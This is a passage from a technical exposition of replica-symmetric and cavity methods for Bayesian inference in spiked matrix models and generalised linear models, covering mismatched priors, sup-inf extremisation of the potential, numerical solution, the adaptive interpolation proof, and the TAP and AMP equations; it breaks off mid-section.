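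The factor $\alpha$ comes from the exponent $M=\alpha N$. The constraints on the overlaps are the same as before, so the terms $-\frac{rq}2$ and $\psi(r)$ do not change. The activations also depend on each student's norm $Q_{aa}$, but in matched inference the prior already fixes this norm at $\rho$, and its multiplier is zero.

With equal overlaps the activations are independent given their shared part $\sqrt q\,\zeta$, so the bracket becomes $\int dy\,\mathbb E_\zeta[\mathcal Z_{\rm out}(y,\sqrt q\,\zeta,\rho-q)^{n+1}]$, where $\mathcal Z_{\rm out}$ is the smoothed likelihood from the cavity argument. Taking $n\to0$ gives

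$$\varphi(q,r)=\alpha\,\Psi_{\rm out}(q)-\frac{rq}2+\psi(r),\qquad \Psi_{\rm out}(q)=\mathbb E_\zeta\int dy\;\mathcal Z_{\rm out}\ln\mathcal Z_{\rm out},$$

the potential for which Barbier and colleagues proved the free entropy formula. $-\Psi_{\rm out}(q)$ is the entropy of a new label for someone who knows the students' mean prediction. For the sign perceptron it is $\ln2$, one full bit, at $q=0$, and falls to zero as $q\to1$. At the stationary point the slope of the free entropy in $\alpha$ is $\Psi_{\rm out}(q)$, so each further example lowers $\mathbb E\ln Z$ by the entropy of its label.

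Stationarity in $q$ now reads $r=2\alpha\,\Psi_{\rm out}'(q)$. Raising $q$ widens the distribution of $\omega=\sqrt q\,\zeta$ and lowers $V=\rho-q$ by the same amount. Gaussian smoothing obeys $\partial_V\mathcal Z_{\rm out}=\frac12\partial_\omega^2\mathcal Z_{\rm out}$, and with this relation most terms of the derivative cancel:

$$\Psi_{\rm out}'(q)=\frac12\,\mathbb E_\zeta\int dy\;\frac{(\partial_\omega\mathcal Z_{\rm out})^2}{\mathcal Z_{\rm out}}=\frac12\,\mathbb E[g^2].$$

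Here $g$ is again the output function, and the result is the cavity equation $r=\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2]$. In linear regression, $\Psi_{\rm out}(q)=-\frac12\ln[2\pi e(\Delta+\rho-q)]$, and differentiating gives $r=\alpha/(\Delta+\rho-q)$.

The calculation for the noisy matrix can be done without the multiplier because the exponent is quadratic in the overlaps. Barbier also derives a potential in $q$ alone, $\varphi(q,\lambda q)$, by applying the Gaussian identity to each $Q_{ab}^2$ instead of inserting delta functions. For generalised linear models, the function $\Psi_{\rm out}$ is not quadratic, and the calculation keeps both $q$ and $r$.

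### Notation in the literature

Most papers write the conjugate parameter as $\hat q$, and the factors around it depend on how they represent the delta function. If the sum runs over ordered pairs $a\ne b$, each pair appears twice and its multiplier is $r/2$. If the Fourier integral runs over real $\hat q$ with an explicit $i$ in the exponent, the stationary point is imaginary, at $\hat q=\pm ir$. Papers that work with the free energy reverse the overall sign of the potential. In a paper on matched inference, one can read $r$ directly from the single-unknown integral, where it is the coefficient of $x\,x^*$ in the exponent.

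Papers also define the signal strength differently. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *Information limits and Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations for spiked matrix models with structured noise*, scale the data so that the signal is $\frac\lambda N x^*_ix^*_j$ and the noise matrix has eigenvalues of order one. For Gaussian noise they get $\hat m=\lambda^2m$, whereas the formula here is $r=\lambda q$.

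| Source | Notation there | Notation here |
|---|---|---|
| Barbier, lecture notes | $\hat q$, with $\hat q/2$ on each ordered pair; free energy | $\hat q=r$; potential is $-\varphi$ |
| Barbier and colleagues, generalised linear models | $r$; free entropy | the same |
| Barbier, Camilli and colleagues | signal strength $\lambda$; $\hat m$ | their $\lambda$ is $\sqrt\lambda$; $\hat m=r$ |
| *Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation* | noise $\Delta$; field $B$ and quadratic coefficient $A$; "free energy" without the minus sign | $\Delta=1/\lambda$; $B=\bar h_i$; $A=r$ |
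| Guo and Verdú | multiuser efficiency $\eta$; load $\beta$ | $r=\eta\times$ signal-to-noise ratio; $\beta=1/\alpha$ |
| *Vertical and reentrant ferromagnetic boundaries below the Nishimori point* | $\rho$ for the strength of the scalar field | $r$ |
| Mézard | field $h$ with weight $e^{\beta hs}$ | cavity field is $\beta h$ |

### What changes when the model is wrong

Suppose that the student has the wrong prior $P_S$ and the wrong noise level, which amounts to an inverse temperature $\beta\ne1$. Then $\mathbb E\,Z^n$ is no longer an average of $Z^{n+1}$ over pure noise, and the teacher is not one more replica. For the noisy matrix the exponent after averaging is

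$$N\lambda\Big[\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{a=1}^nQ_{*a}^2+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{1\le a<b\le n}Q_{ab}^2+\frac{\beta(\beta-1)}4\sum_{a=1}^nQ_{aa}^2\Big].$$

The three sums have different coefficients, so the overlap $m$ with the teacher, the overlap $q$ between students and the students' squared norm per unknown, $v$, need separate values. Each has its own conjugate parameter, and in the limit $n\to0$ the potential becomes

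$$\begin{aligned}\varphi=\;&\lambda\Big[\frac{\beta m^2}2-\frac{\beta^2q^2}4+\frac{\beta(\beta-1)v^2}4\Big]-\hat mm+\frac{\hat qq}2+\frac{\hat vv}2\\&+\mathbb E\ln\int dP_S(x)\,\exp\Big\{\big(\hat m\,x^*+\sqrt{\hat q}\,z\big)x-\frac{\hat q+\hat v}2x^2\Big\}.\end{aligned}$$

The stationarity conditions include $\hat m=\beta\lambda m$, $\hat q=\beta^2\lambda q$ and $\hat v=\beta(1-\beta)\lambda v$. The field has mean $\hat m\,x^*$, variance $\hat q$ and quadratic coefficient $\hat q+\hat v$, and the coefficients $\hat m$, $\hat q$ and $\hat q+\hat v$ need no longer be equal. As a measurement of $x^*$, the field has signal-to-noise ratio $\hat m^2/\hat q$, but the student weighs it as if the ratio were $\hat q+\hat v$.

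For matched inference the Nishimori identity gives $m=q$ and $v=\rho$, so $\hat m=\hat q=r$ and $\hat v=0$, and the expression reduces to the two-variable potential. The reduction is much larger for noise matrices with correlated entries, where Barbier, Camilli and colleagues start from nine numbers and four functions and, with the help of the same identity, end with one scalar equation for the overlap.

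For $\pm1$ entries $v=1$, and the quadratic term is constant. The remaining equations are

$$m=\mathbb E\tanh\big(\beta\lambda m+\beta\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z\big),\qquad q=\mathbb E\tanh^2\big(\beta\lambda m+\beta\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z\big).$$

At $\lambda=2$ they give the following.

| $\beta$ | $m$ | $q$ | actual error $1-2m+q$ | error the student expects, $1-q$ | signal-to-noise ratio of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
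| 0.75 | 0.518 | 0.444 | 0.408 | 0.556 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.677 | 0.762 | 0.408 | 0.238 | 1.20 |

Using the wrong $\beta$ reduces accuracy only slightly. Taking the sign of the field mislabels 13.6% of the unknowns in both mismatched cases, against 13.3% in the matched one. But the students' estimates of their own error are far off, too high at $\beta=0.75$ and more than 40% too low at $\beta=1.5$.

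Linear regression needs only two numbers for the field, because the coefficient of $x^*$ in its mean always equals the quadratic coefficient. Guo and Verdú give one equation for the noise that is really present in the scalar channel and one for the noise that the student assumes. In the notation here, with an assumed noise variance $\Delta_S$, the two signal-to-noise ratios are

$$\frac{\alpha}{\Delta+E}\quad\text{(actual)},\qquad\frac{\alpha}{\Delta_S+V}\quad\text{(assumed)},$$

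where $E$ is the mean squared error and $V$ the student's posterior variance. This covers many practical estimators, since standard receivers are posterior means for a wrong model. A student with a Gaussian prior becomes the single-user matched filter as $\Delta_S\to\infty$, the best linear estimator at $\Delta_S=\Delta$ and, as $\Delta_S\to0$, the decorrelator, which cancels the interference between users without regard to the noise. In the matched case Guo and Verdú set the two ratios equal on the assumption of replica symmetry, and warned that unequal solutions might exist if it failed. The Nishimori identity settles the point, because it makes $E$ and $V$ equal.

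With a wrong model, the three overlaps $m$, $q$ and $v$ may not be enough. In *An inference problem in a mismatched setting*, Camilli, Contucci and Mingione (2021) prove an exact formula for the free energy when the student knows nothing of the true prior and fits the noisy matrix with $\pm1$ unknowns. In this formula, the overlap with the teacher is a number, but the overlap between students is a probability distribution, which need not concentrate on one value.

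Assuming the wrong noise level can also lead to the spin glass phase seen in the cavity equations, where students overlap with each other but not with the teacher. In numerical phase diagrams for Ising spins on a three-dimensional lattice, *Phase Transitions in Mismatched Bayesian Inference for the Ising Model* (2026) finds this "overconfident" phase when the student assumes less noise than the data contain. If the student assumes at least as much noise as the data contain, the student-student and student-teacher overlaps vanish at the same transition. A student can correct the mismatch before starting the inference by recovering the signal strength and noise level from the first two moments of the data, which requires no posterior sampling.

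## Extremising the potential and solving the equations

The free entropy of matched inference is the value of the potential $\varphi(q,r)$ at one of its stationary points. Finding that point, which replica papers call "extremising" the potential, requires minimising over one variable and then maximising over the other.

### A minimum over r, then a maximum over q

Both running models have a potential of the form

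$$\varphi(q,r)=G(q)-\frac{rq}{2}+\psi(r),\qquad G(q)=\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}\ \text{ or }\ \alpha\Psi_{\rm out}(q).$$

At fixed $q$, only the last two terms vary with $r$. The function $\psi$ is convex because $\psi''(r)=\frac12\mathbb E[v^2]$, where $v$ is the posterior variance in the effective scalar channel. This is the one-variable case of Reeves and Pfister's formula for the derivative of the mean squared error. So $\psi(r)-rq/2$ has a single minimum over $r\ge0$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $q=\mathbb E[x^*\langle x\rangle_r]$.

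The minimum value measures how rare it is for a vector to have overlap $q$ with the teacher. For a Gaussian prior of variance 1 it equals $\frac q2+\frac12\ln(1-q)$. For $\pm1$ entries it falls from $0$ at $q=0$ to $-\ln2$ at $q=1$, and $-\ln 2$ is the logarithm, per unknown, of the fraction $2^{-N}$ of vectors that coincide with the teacher. Against this cost stands $G(q)$, which grows with $q$ because vectors closer to the teacher fit the data better. The free entropy is the largest value of the sum:

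$$\lim_{N\to\infty}F_N=\sup_{0\le q\le\rho}\ \inf_{r\ge0}\ \varphi(q,r).$$

Taking the supremum over $q$ before the infimum over $r$ gives the wrong value. Since $G$ is convex, $\varphi$ at fixed $r$ is convex in $q$, so its maximum lies at an endpoint, $q=0$ or $q=\rho$. For $\pm1$ entries at $\lambda=2$, $\inf_r\sup_q\varphi$ is $0.163$, while the correct value is $0.041$. The infimum is reached at $r=1$, where neither self-consistency equation holds.

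One may, however, exchange the roles of the two variables and compute $\sup_r\inf_q\varphi$. Barbier and colleagues prove that the result is the same. Define the conjugate functions $\psi^\star(q)=\sup_r\{\frac{rq}2-\psi(r)\}$ and $G^\star(r)=\sup_q\{\frac{rq}2-G(q)\}$. Because $G$ is convex and non-decreasing, conjugating it twice returns $G$, and the same holds for $\psi$. Therefore

$$\sup_q\inf_r\varphi=\sup_q\{G(q)-\psi^\star(q)\}=\sup_q\sup_r\Big\{\frac{rq}2-G^\star(r)-\psi^\star(q)\Big\}=\sup_r\{\psi(r)-G^\star(r)\}=\sup_r\inf_q\varphi ,$$

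and the middle step is harmless because two suprema always commute.

### The sign change at n → 0

In spin glass calculations, the limit $n\to0$ turns the maximum over $q$ into a minimum because the number of replica pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, is positive for $n\ge2$ but negative for $0<n<1$. Barbier points out that this does not happen in matched inference, where the pair count includes the teacher and stays positive.

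For $\pm1$ entries, putting $r=\lambda q$ into the two potentials and expanding near $q=0$ makes the difference visible:

$$\text{with a teacher:}\quad \psi(\lambda q)-\frac{\lambda q^2}4=\frac{\lambda(\lambda-1)}4q^2+\dots$$

$$\text{without:}\quad \mathbb E\ln\cosh\big(\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z\big)-\frac{\lambda q}2+\frac{\lambda q^2}4=\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}4q^2+\dots$$

For $\lambda<1$ the right solution is $q=0$ in both models. It is a maximum of the potential in the noisy matrix model and a minimum in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, so code written for one will pick the wrong solution in the other.

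### Why joint optimisation fails

At the correct solution for the noisy matrix, $\varphi$ has a minimum in $r$ at fixed $q$ and also a minimum in $q$ at fixed $r$. Yet the point is not a minimum in both variables together. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda/2&-1/2\\-1/2&\psi''(r)\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det=\frac14\big(\lambda\,\mathbb E[v^2]-1\big).$$

For $\pm1$ entries at $\lambda=2$, $\mathbb E[v^2]\approx0.26$, so the determinant is negative and the solution is a saddle. The potential falls when $q$ and $r$ increase or decrease together.

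A general-purpose minimiser started near the saddle moves away in one of these two directions. One leads to $q=r=0$, where $\varphi=0$ and the Hessian determinant is $(\lambda-1)/4$, so this uninformative solution is a local minimum for $\lambda>1$. The other leads to the corner $q=1$, $r\to\infty$, where $\varphi=\lambda/4-\ln2$, or about $-0.193$ at $\lambda=2$. A maximiser also fails, because the potential grows without bound as $r\to\infty$ at any fixed $q<1$.

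The quantity $\lambda\,\mathbb E[v^2]$ is also the slope of the update $q\mapsto2\psi'(\lambda q)$ at its fixed point. A solution is therefore a saddle of this kind exactly when the iteration converges to it from nearby starting points.

### A potential in q alone

Eliminating one variable first leaves an ordinary maximisation. For the noisy matrix there are two ways to do it. Minimising over $r$ gives $U(q)=\inf_r\varphi(q,r)$, and substituting $r=\lambda q$ gives

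$$W(q)=\varphi(q,\lambda q)=\psi(\lambda q)-\frac{\lambda q^2}4 .$$

Since $W$ evaluates $\varphi$ at one particular $r$, $W(q)\ge U(q)$, with equality where both self-consistency equations hold. For a Gaussian prior of variance 1 the two functions are

$$U(q)=\frac{\lambda q^2}4+\frac q2+\frac12\ln(1-q),\qquad W(q)=\frac{\lambda q}2-\frac{\lambda q^2}4-\frac12\ln(1+\lambda q).$$

| $q$ | $W$ at $\lambda=0.5$ | $U$ at $\lambda=0.5$ | $W$ at $\lambda=2$ | $U$ at $\lambda=2$ |
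|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.004 | −0.011 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | −0.018 | −0.065 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.75 | −0.042 | −0.248 | 0.011 | −0.037 |

Below $\lambda=1$, both curves start at zero and decrease, so the maximum is at $q=0$. Above $\lambda=1$, they rise to a single peak at the non-zero solution and then fall. The same holds for $\pm1$ entries, where the peak at $\lambda=2$ has height $0.041$ and is at $q=0.618$. As $\lambda$ increases through 1, the origin changes from a maximum to a local minimum, and the peak moves away from it continuously.

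Just above the threshold, the peak is very low. For the Gaussian prior, its height grows like $(\lambda-1)^3/12$ and is $7\times10^{-5}$ at $\lambda=1.1$. Solving the stationarity equation is therefore better in this region than comparing values of the potential on a grid.

The slope of $W$ is

$$W'(q)=\frac\lambda2\big[2\psi'(\lambda q)-q\big],$$

which has the sign of the next iterate minus the current one. Each update thus moves uphill on $W$. It cannot jump over a peak either, because $\psi'$ is increasing.

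Barbier writes the same function in terms of mutual information. Subtracting $W$ from $\lambda\rho^2/4$ gives

$$i(q)=\frac\lambda4(\rho-q)^2+I\big(x^*;\sqrt{\lambda q}\,x^*+z\big),$$

and the mutual information per unknown between the teacher and the matrix is the minimum of $i$ over $q$.

In linear regression it is easier to eliminate $q$ and keep $r$. The equation $r=\alpha/(\Delta+\rho-q)$ fixes $q$, and the mutual information per unknown becomes

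$$\min_{r\ge0}\Big\{I\big(x^*;\sqrt r\,x^*+z\big)+\frac\alpha2\Big[\ln\frac{\alpha}{\Delta r}+\frac{\Delta r}\alpha-1\Big]\Big\},$$

which at $\Delta=1$ is the function that Reeves and Pfister minimise. With Gaussian weights and $\alpha=\Delta=1$, the minimum is $0.290$ nats, at $r=0.618$. For the sign perceptron with Gaussian weights, minimising over $r$ leaves $\frac q2+\frac12\ln(1-q)+\alpha\Psi_{\rm out}(q)$, to be maximised over $q$.

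### A numerical procedure

The only hard part of the computation is evaluating a few one-dimensional Gaussian averages. Gauss–Hermite quadrature approximates $\mathbb E f(z)$ by a weighted sum of $f$ at well-chosen points and is exact for polynomials of low degree. Functions such as $\tanh$ are not close to polynomials, so the errors are large when few points are used. Five-point quadrature gives $0.755$ for $\mathbb E\tanh(2+\sqrt2z)$ and $0.741$ for $\mathbb E\tanh^2(2+\sqrt2z)$, although the Nishimori identity requires the two to be equal. A plain sum over evenly spaced points from $-4.5$ to $4.5$, at spacing $0.5$, gives $0.769$ for both.

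For the sign perceptron, $r$ is harder to compute numerically as $q\to1$, because only values of $u=\sqrt{q/(1-q)}\,z$ of order one contribute to the integral and a fixed grid in $z$ misses them. Integrating over $u$ instead solves this. Beyond $|u|\approx38$, the integrand $\varphi(u)^2/[H(u)H(-u)]$ evaluates to zero divided by zero in double precision, so the code should set it to zero.

Given these averages, the procedure alternates between the two equations:

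$$r_t=2G'(q_t),\qquad q_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,q_t+\gamma\cdot2\psi'(r_t).$$

The damping factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma=1$ means no damping. In matched inference $G'$ and $\psi'$ are both non-decreasing, so the undamped iterates approach the solution from one side without oscillating. Damping helps when the model is mismatched or when quadrature errors break this monotonicity.

For $\pm1$ entries at $\lambda=2$, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by about $0.52$, so each decimal digit of accuracy takes three or four steps. At $\lambda=1.1$ the factor is about $0.91$ and each digit takes about 25 steps, so a root finder is quicker.

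Barbier and colleagues run the iteration from $q=0$ and from $q=\rho$. Because the iteration is monotone, the iterates increase from $q=0$ to the smallest solution and decrease from $q=\rho$ to the largest. If the two limits are equal, the solution is unique. If they differ, one must look for further solutions between them and compare the values of $\varphi$. In the noisy matrix problem with a symmetric prior, $q=0$ is a solution, so the lower run should start from a small positive number.

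Three tests can catch mistakes in the code. When the data carry no information ($\lambda\to0$ or $\alpha\to0$), $q$ must tend to the square of the prior mean. When the noise vanishes in the matrix model ($\lambda\to\infty$), $q$ must tend to $\rho$. For the sign perceptron with $\pm1$ weights, $\varphi$ at the perfect-learning solution must equal $-\ln2$.

The central differences $[\varphi(q+\epsilon,r)-\varphi(q-\epsilon,r)]/2\epsilon$ and the corresponding ones in $r$ must vanish at the solution. The most common mistake, a wrong factor of 2 in the definition of the conjugate parameter, makes them nonzero. The test is useful only if the code computes $\psi$ directly from its defining integral, not by integrating $\psi'$.

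### Mutual information and mean squared error

A sharper check uses the I-MMSE relation, which ties the mutual information to the minimum mean squared error (MMSE). Let $x^*$ be a vector with any prior, its components independent or not, and let $y=\sqrt s\,x^*+w$ with standard Gaussian noise $w$. Comparing the density of $y$ with that of pure noise gives the mutual information

$$I(s)=\frac s2\,\mathbb E\|x^*\|^2-\mathbb E\ln\int dP(x)\,\exp\Big\{\big(s\,x^*+\sqrt s\,w\big)\cdot x-\frac s2\|x\|^2\Big\}.$$

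The steps that gave $\psi'(r)$ in the replica section apply to each component, so the expected logarithm has derivative $\frac12\mathbb E\|\langle x\rangle\|^2$. Hence

$$\frac{dI}{ds}=\frac12\Big(\mathbb E\|x^*\|^2-\mathbb E\|\langle x\rangle\|^2\Big)=\frac12\,\mathbb E\|x^*-\langle x\rangle\|^2 .$$

The derivative of the mutual information with respect to the signal-to-noise ratio $s$ is half the MMSE. One can also see this by raising $s$ to $s+ds$ with a second, very weak measurement. A weak Gaussian measurement of a quantity with variance $v$ gives $\frac12v\,ds$ nats of information, whatever the quantity's distribution. Here $v$ is the variance left after the first measurement.

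In the noisy matrix, the measured vector consists of the $N(N-1)/2$ products $x^*_ix^*_j$, each at signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda/N$. The relation then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\frac{I(x^*;Y)}N\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{\rho^2-q^2}4 .$$

The one-variable potential must give the same slope. At its minimum $q$ is stationary, so only the explicit dependence of $i(q)$ on $\lambda$ contributes, and

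$$\frac{(\rho-q)^2}4+\frac q2(\rho-q)=\frac{\rho^2-q^2}4 .$$

Barbier uses this agreement to derive the optimal error from a proof of the free entropy formula. The mutual information is concave in $\lambda$, and when concave functions converge, their slopes also converge wherever the limit is differentiable.

In the $\pm1$ case, one can check a computed curve by integrating the slope of the mutual information over $\lambda$. The slope is $\frac14$ up to $\lambda=1$, so the mutual information there is $0.25$. At $\lambda=1$, $1.5$ and $2$ the overlaps are $0$, $0.39$ and $0.618$, which give slopes of $0.250$, $0.212$ and $0.155$. Simpson's rule then gives an area of $0.209$ between 1 and 2. The total, $0.459$, agrees with $\frac\lambda4-\varphi$ at $\lambda=2$. Over all $\lambda$ the area must equal $\ln2$, the entropy of one label. Mistakenly following the solution $q=0$ above the threshold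 would give a mutual information of $\lambda/4$, which is impossible for $\lambda>2.77$ because it exceeds $\ln2$.

The scalar error $M(s)$ can be checked against a result of Reeves and Pfister, who prove that $1/M(s)-s$ never decreases as $s$ grows. For $\pm1$ unknowns, this quantity is $1$ at $s=0$, $1.22$ at $s=1$ and $2.33$ at $s=2$.

In a learning problem one can vary $\alpha$ as well. Reeves and Pfister show that when the labels are independent given the weights, as they are here, each further observation adds, on average, no more information than the one before. A computed mutual information must therefore be concave in $\alpha$. In linear regression its slope in $\alpha$ is $\frac12\ln(1+E/\Delta)$, which is $0.241$ for Gaussian weights at $\alpha=\Delta=1$. Its slope in $1/\Delta$ is $\frac\alpha2\cdot\frac{\Delta E}{\Delta+E}$, or $0.191$ at the same point. The factor $\frac{\Delta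 E}{\Delta+E}$ is the error on the activations of the training examples, which is smaller than $E$ because the student has seen their labels.

### The proof by adaptive interpolation

Barbier and colleagues prove the formula $\sup_q\inf_r\varphi$ for generalised linear models under mild conditions. The prior must have a finite third moment and at least two possible values. The entries of $\Phi$ must meet the same independence and moment conditions as in the result on the limiting overlap. The output must be an almost everywhere continuous function of the activation and have a finite moment of order slightly above two. The labels must either contain some additive Gaussian noise, however weak, or take discrete values, as in the sign perceptron. With continuous labels and no noise, the free entropy generally has no finite limit. The theorem also requires the matched setting, because the proof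 uses the Nishimori identity throughout.

The proof gradually replaces the real data with scalar measurements while keeping track of the information. Barbier and Macris (2017) give an early version for the noisy matrix in *The stochastic interpolation method*. They split the matrix into $K$ independent copies, each with $K$ times the noise variance, which together carry the same information as the original. They then replace the copies one by one. In place of copy $k$, each unknown receives a direct Gaussian measurement with signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda m_k/K$, where the numbers $m_k$ can be chosen freely. After $K$ steps, only $N$ separate scalar channels remain. Earlier proofs relied on specially designed algorithms, information-theoretic arguments or a rigorous cavity method, and Barbier and Macris describe all of them as long and technically involved.

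In the continuous version, which Barbier sets out in full, a time $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The matrix has signal strength $(1-t)\lambda$, and each unknown also has a direct measurement whose signal-to-noise ratio has grown to $\lambda\int_0^tq(s)\,ds$. The function $q(t)$ is the rate of exchange between the two kinds of data. Applying the I-MMSE relation to both gives the change of the mutual information with $t$, and integrating it produces an identity. With $Q$ the overlap between a student and the teacher at time $t$, and $\bar q=\int_0^1q(t)\,dt$,

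$$\frac{I(x^*;Y)}N=i(\bar q)+\frac\lambda4\int_0^1\Big[(q(t)-\bar q)^2-\mathbb E\big\langle(Q-\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle)^2\big\rangle-\big(\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle-q(t)\big)^2\Big]dt+o(1).$$

Two choices of $q(t)$ finish the proof. One is to hold $q(t)$ constant at the minimiser of $i$. The first square then vanishes and the other two terms can only lower the result, so the mutual information per unknown is at most $\min_q i(q)$ in the limit.

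The opposite bound uses an adaptive exchange rate, with $q(t)=\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle$ at each time $t$. This condition is a differential equation, because the overlap at time $t$ depends on how much direct information the unknowns have received so far, and it has a unique solution. The last square is then zero. The middle term vanishes because the overlap concentrates, which the proof ensures by adding a vanishing amount of direct information at the start. The first square is nonnegative, so the mutual information is at least $i(\bar q)$, and hence at least the minimum of $i$.

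In a generalised linear model the interpolation acts on two fronts. Each weight gradually gains a direct measurement of strength $\int r$. Each activation gradually gives way to a sum of two Gaussians, of which the student knows one, with variance $\int q$, and must infer the other. The identity for the free entropy becomes

$$F_N=\psi\Big(\int_0^1r\,dt\Big)+\alpha\Psi_{\rm out}\Big(\int_0^1q\,dt\Big)-\frac12\int_0^1r\,q\,dt+o(1),$$

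provided that $q(t)$ follows the overlap. A constant $r$ turns the right side into $\varphi(\bar q,r)$, which is at least $\inf_q\varphi(q,r)$, so $F_N$ is at least $\sup_r\inf_q\varphi$ in the limit. Choosing $r(t)=2\alpha\Psi_{\rm out}'(q(t))$ instead makes $q(t)$ the minimiser of $\varphi$ at fixed $r(t)$. Convexity of $\psi$ and $\Psi_{\rm out}$ then bounds $F_N$ from above by the same number. The proof therefore arrives at $\sup_r\inf_q$, and the exchange argument with conjugate functions turns it into $\sup_q\inf_r$.

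This argument first assumes Gaussian inputs, a bounded prior and a smooth output function. To extend it to other input distributions, Barbier and colleagues replace the entries of $\Phi$ one at a time. Each replacement changes the free entropy by at most a constant times $N^{-5/2}$, and there are about $N^2$ of them, so the total change vanishes like $N^{-1/2}$. For discrete labels, they add Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$ and then remove it. The noise changes the mutual information per example by at most $100\,e^{-1/(16\Delta)}$. This bound does not depend on $N$, so they can take $\Delta\to0$ after $N\to\infty$.

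## Computing the effective fields for a single dataset

The equations for $q$ and $r$ give the distribution of the cavity fields over all the unknowns, but not the field of each one. For a single matrix $Y$, we need the field $\bar h_i$ of each unknown $i$ because it determines that unknown's marginal. Deleting each unknown in turn and averaging over the $N$ cavity posteriors would be no easier than the original problem. In 1977 Thouless, Anderson and Palmer (TAP) wrote down equations for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet that avoid the deletions, and the same equations work for the noisy matrix.

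### The TAP equations

Let $m_i=\langle x_i\rangle$ be the posterior means. The full local field of $x_i$ has posterior mean $\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}m_j$, which needs only the data and the means. Subtracting the back-reaction found in the cavity argument gives the cavity field without deleting anything. Write $\eta(h,r)$ for the mean of the law proportional to $P_X(x)\,e^{hx-rx^2/2}$, which is $\tanh h$ for $\pm1$ entries. The TAP equations are

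$$\bar h_i=\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}m_j-\lambda(\rho-q)\,m_i,\qquad m_i=\eta(\bar h_i,\lambda q),\qquad q=\frac1N\sum_im_i^2 .$$

The subtracted term is the Onsager correction. For a symmetric prior, $m$ refers to one of the two global signs.

For $\pm1$ entries the solutions are the stationary points of

$$\Phi(m)=\frac1N\sum_i\big[\mathcal H(m_i)-\ln2\big]+\frac1{2N}\sum_{i\ne j}J_{ij}m_im_j+\frac\lambda4(1-Q)^2,\qquad Q=\frac1N\sum_im_i^2,$$

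where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of a $\pm1$ variable with the given mean. Setting the derivative in $m_i$ to zero gives $\mathrm{artanh}\,m_i=\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-\lambda(1-Q)m_i$. *TAP free energy, spin glasses, and variational inference* traces the function, up to sign, to an expansion of the free energy in the strength of the couplings. Its three terms come from the first three orders, and physicists expect the rest to vanish as $N$ grows.

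The value of $\Phi$ at a solution is the replica-symmetric free entropy. A spin in a field $h$ has entropy $\ln(2\cosh h)-h\tanh h$, and for $h=r+\sqrt r\,z$ Gaussian integration by parts gives $\mathbb E[h\tanh h]=r$. Putting the TAP equation into the coupling term then yields

$$\Phi=\mathbb E\ln\cosh h-\frac r2+\frac\lambda4(1-q^2)=\varphi(q,\lambda q)+\frac\lambda4 ,$$

and $\lambda/4$ is the constant that the Ising form of the posterior leaves out of $Z$.

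### What naive mean-field theory gets wrong

Without the Onsager correction the equations become $m_i=\tanh\big(\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j\big)$. The means of the product distribution closest to the posterior in relative entropy satisfy these equations. Statisticians call this method naive mean field, and much of variational inference uses it.

Naive mean field already fails at $m=0$, the correct answer for $\lambda<1$. Its free energy has curvature matrix $I-J$ there. For $\lambda\le1$ the largest eigenvalue of $J$ tends to $2\sqrt\lambda$, so the smallest curvature tends to $1-2\sqrt\lambda$, which is negative for $\lambda>\frac14$. The Onsager correction adds $\lambda$ to every curvature, so the smallest becomes $1+\lambda-2\sqrt\lambda=(1-\sqrt\lambda)^2$, which is positive for all $\lambda$ below the true threshold at $\lambda=1$.

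Between $\lambda=\frac14$ and $\lambda=1$, naive mean field therefore finds structure that does not exist. Ghorbani, Javadi and Montanari (2018), in *An Instability in Variational Inference for Topic Models*, proved that every local minimum in this range has means of order one for a positive fraction of the unknowns. In the two-camp example, the output would seem to assign people to camps confidently, but no more than half of the assignments would be right. Ghorbani et al. found the same instability in topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of themes.

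The error remains even when the signal is strong. *TAP free energy, spin glasses, and variational inference* proves that, for every sufficiently large constant $\lambda$, all solutions of the naive equations stay a fixed distance from the posterior mean, measured on the matrix of products $x_ix_j$.

Naive mean field fails less severely for linear regression with a Gaussian prior. The posterior is Gaussian, and naive mean field gives its exact mean but underestimates the variance of each weight, because it treats all the other weights as known. The variance it gives is $1/(1+\alpha/\Delta)$, which at $\alpha=\Delta=1$ is $0.5$ instead of the correct $0.618$.

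### Approximate message passing

The TAP equations are $N$ coupled nonlinear equations, and the obvious way to solve them is to iterate. This requires choosing which iterate of $m_i$ to use in the Onsager correction.

The cavity argument settles this if one carries it out step by step. Let $m^t_{k\to i}$ be the estimate of $x_k$ at step $t$ computed without $x_i$, so that the next cavity field is $h_i^{t+1}=\sum_kJ_{ik}m^t_{k\to i}$. The field on $k$ at step $t$ contained the term $J_{ki}m_i^{t-1}$. Leaving it out changes the estimate by the slope of $\eta$, which is the variance $v_k^t=\partial_h\eta(h_k^t,r_t)$:

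$$m^t_{k\to i}\approx m_k^t-v_k^tJ_{ki}\,m_i^{t-1}.$$

Inserting this into the field, and using the fact that $J_{ik}^2$ averages to $\lambda/N$, gives

$$h_i^{t+1}=\sum_{k\ne i}J_{ik}m_k^t-b_t\,m_i^{t-1},\qquad b_t=\frac\lambda N\sum_kv_k^t .$$

The variance has index $t$ and the mean has index $t-1$ because the influence of $x_i$ takes two steps to reach its neighbours and return. Using $m_i^t$ instead leaves the fixed points unchanged but spoils the cancellation at every step before convergence.

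The recursion with separate messages for every pair is a form of belief propagation, which Gallager introduced in the 1960s for decoding. According to Montanari, physicists had long used such recursions to calculate averages without regarding them as algorithms, and the two lines of work met between 2000 and 2005. Replacing the $N^2$ messages with $N$ fields and a correction gives approximate message passing (AMP).

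For the noisy matrix with a prior of mean zero and variance one, and $\lambda>1$, the algorithm runs as follows.

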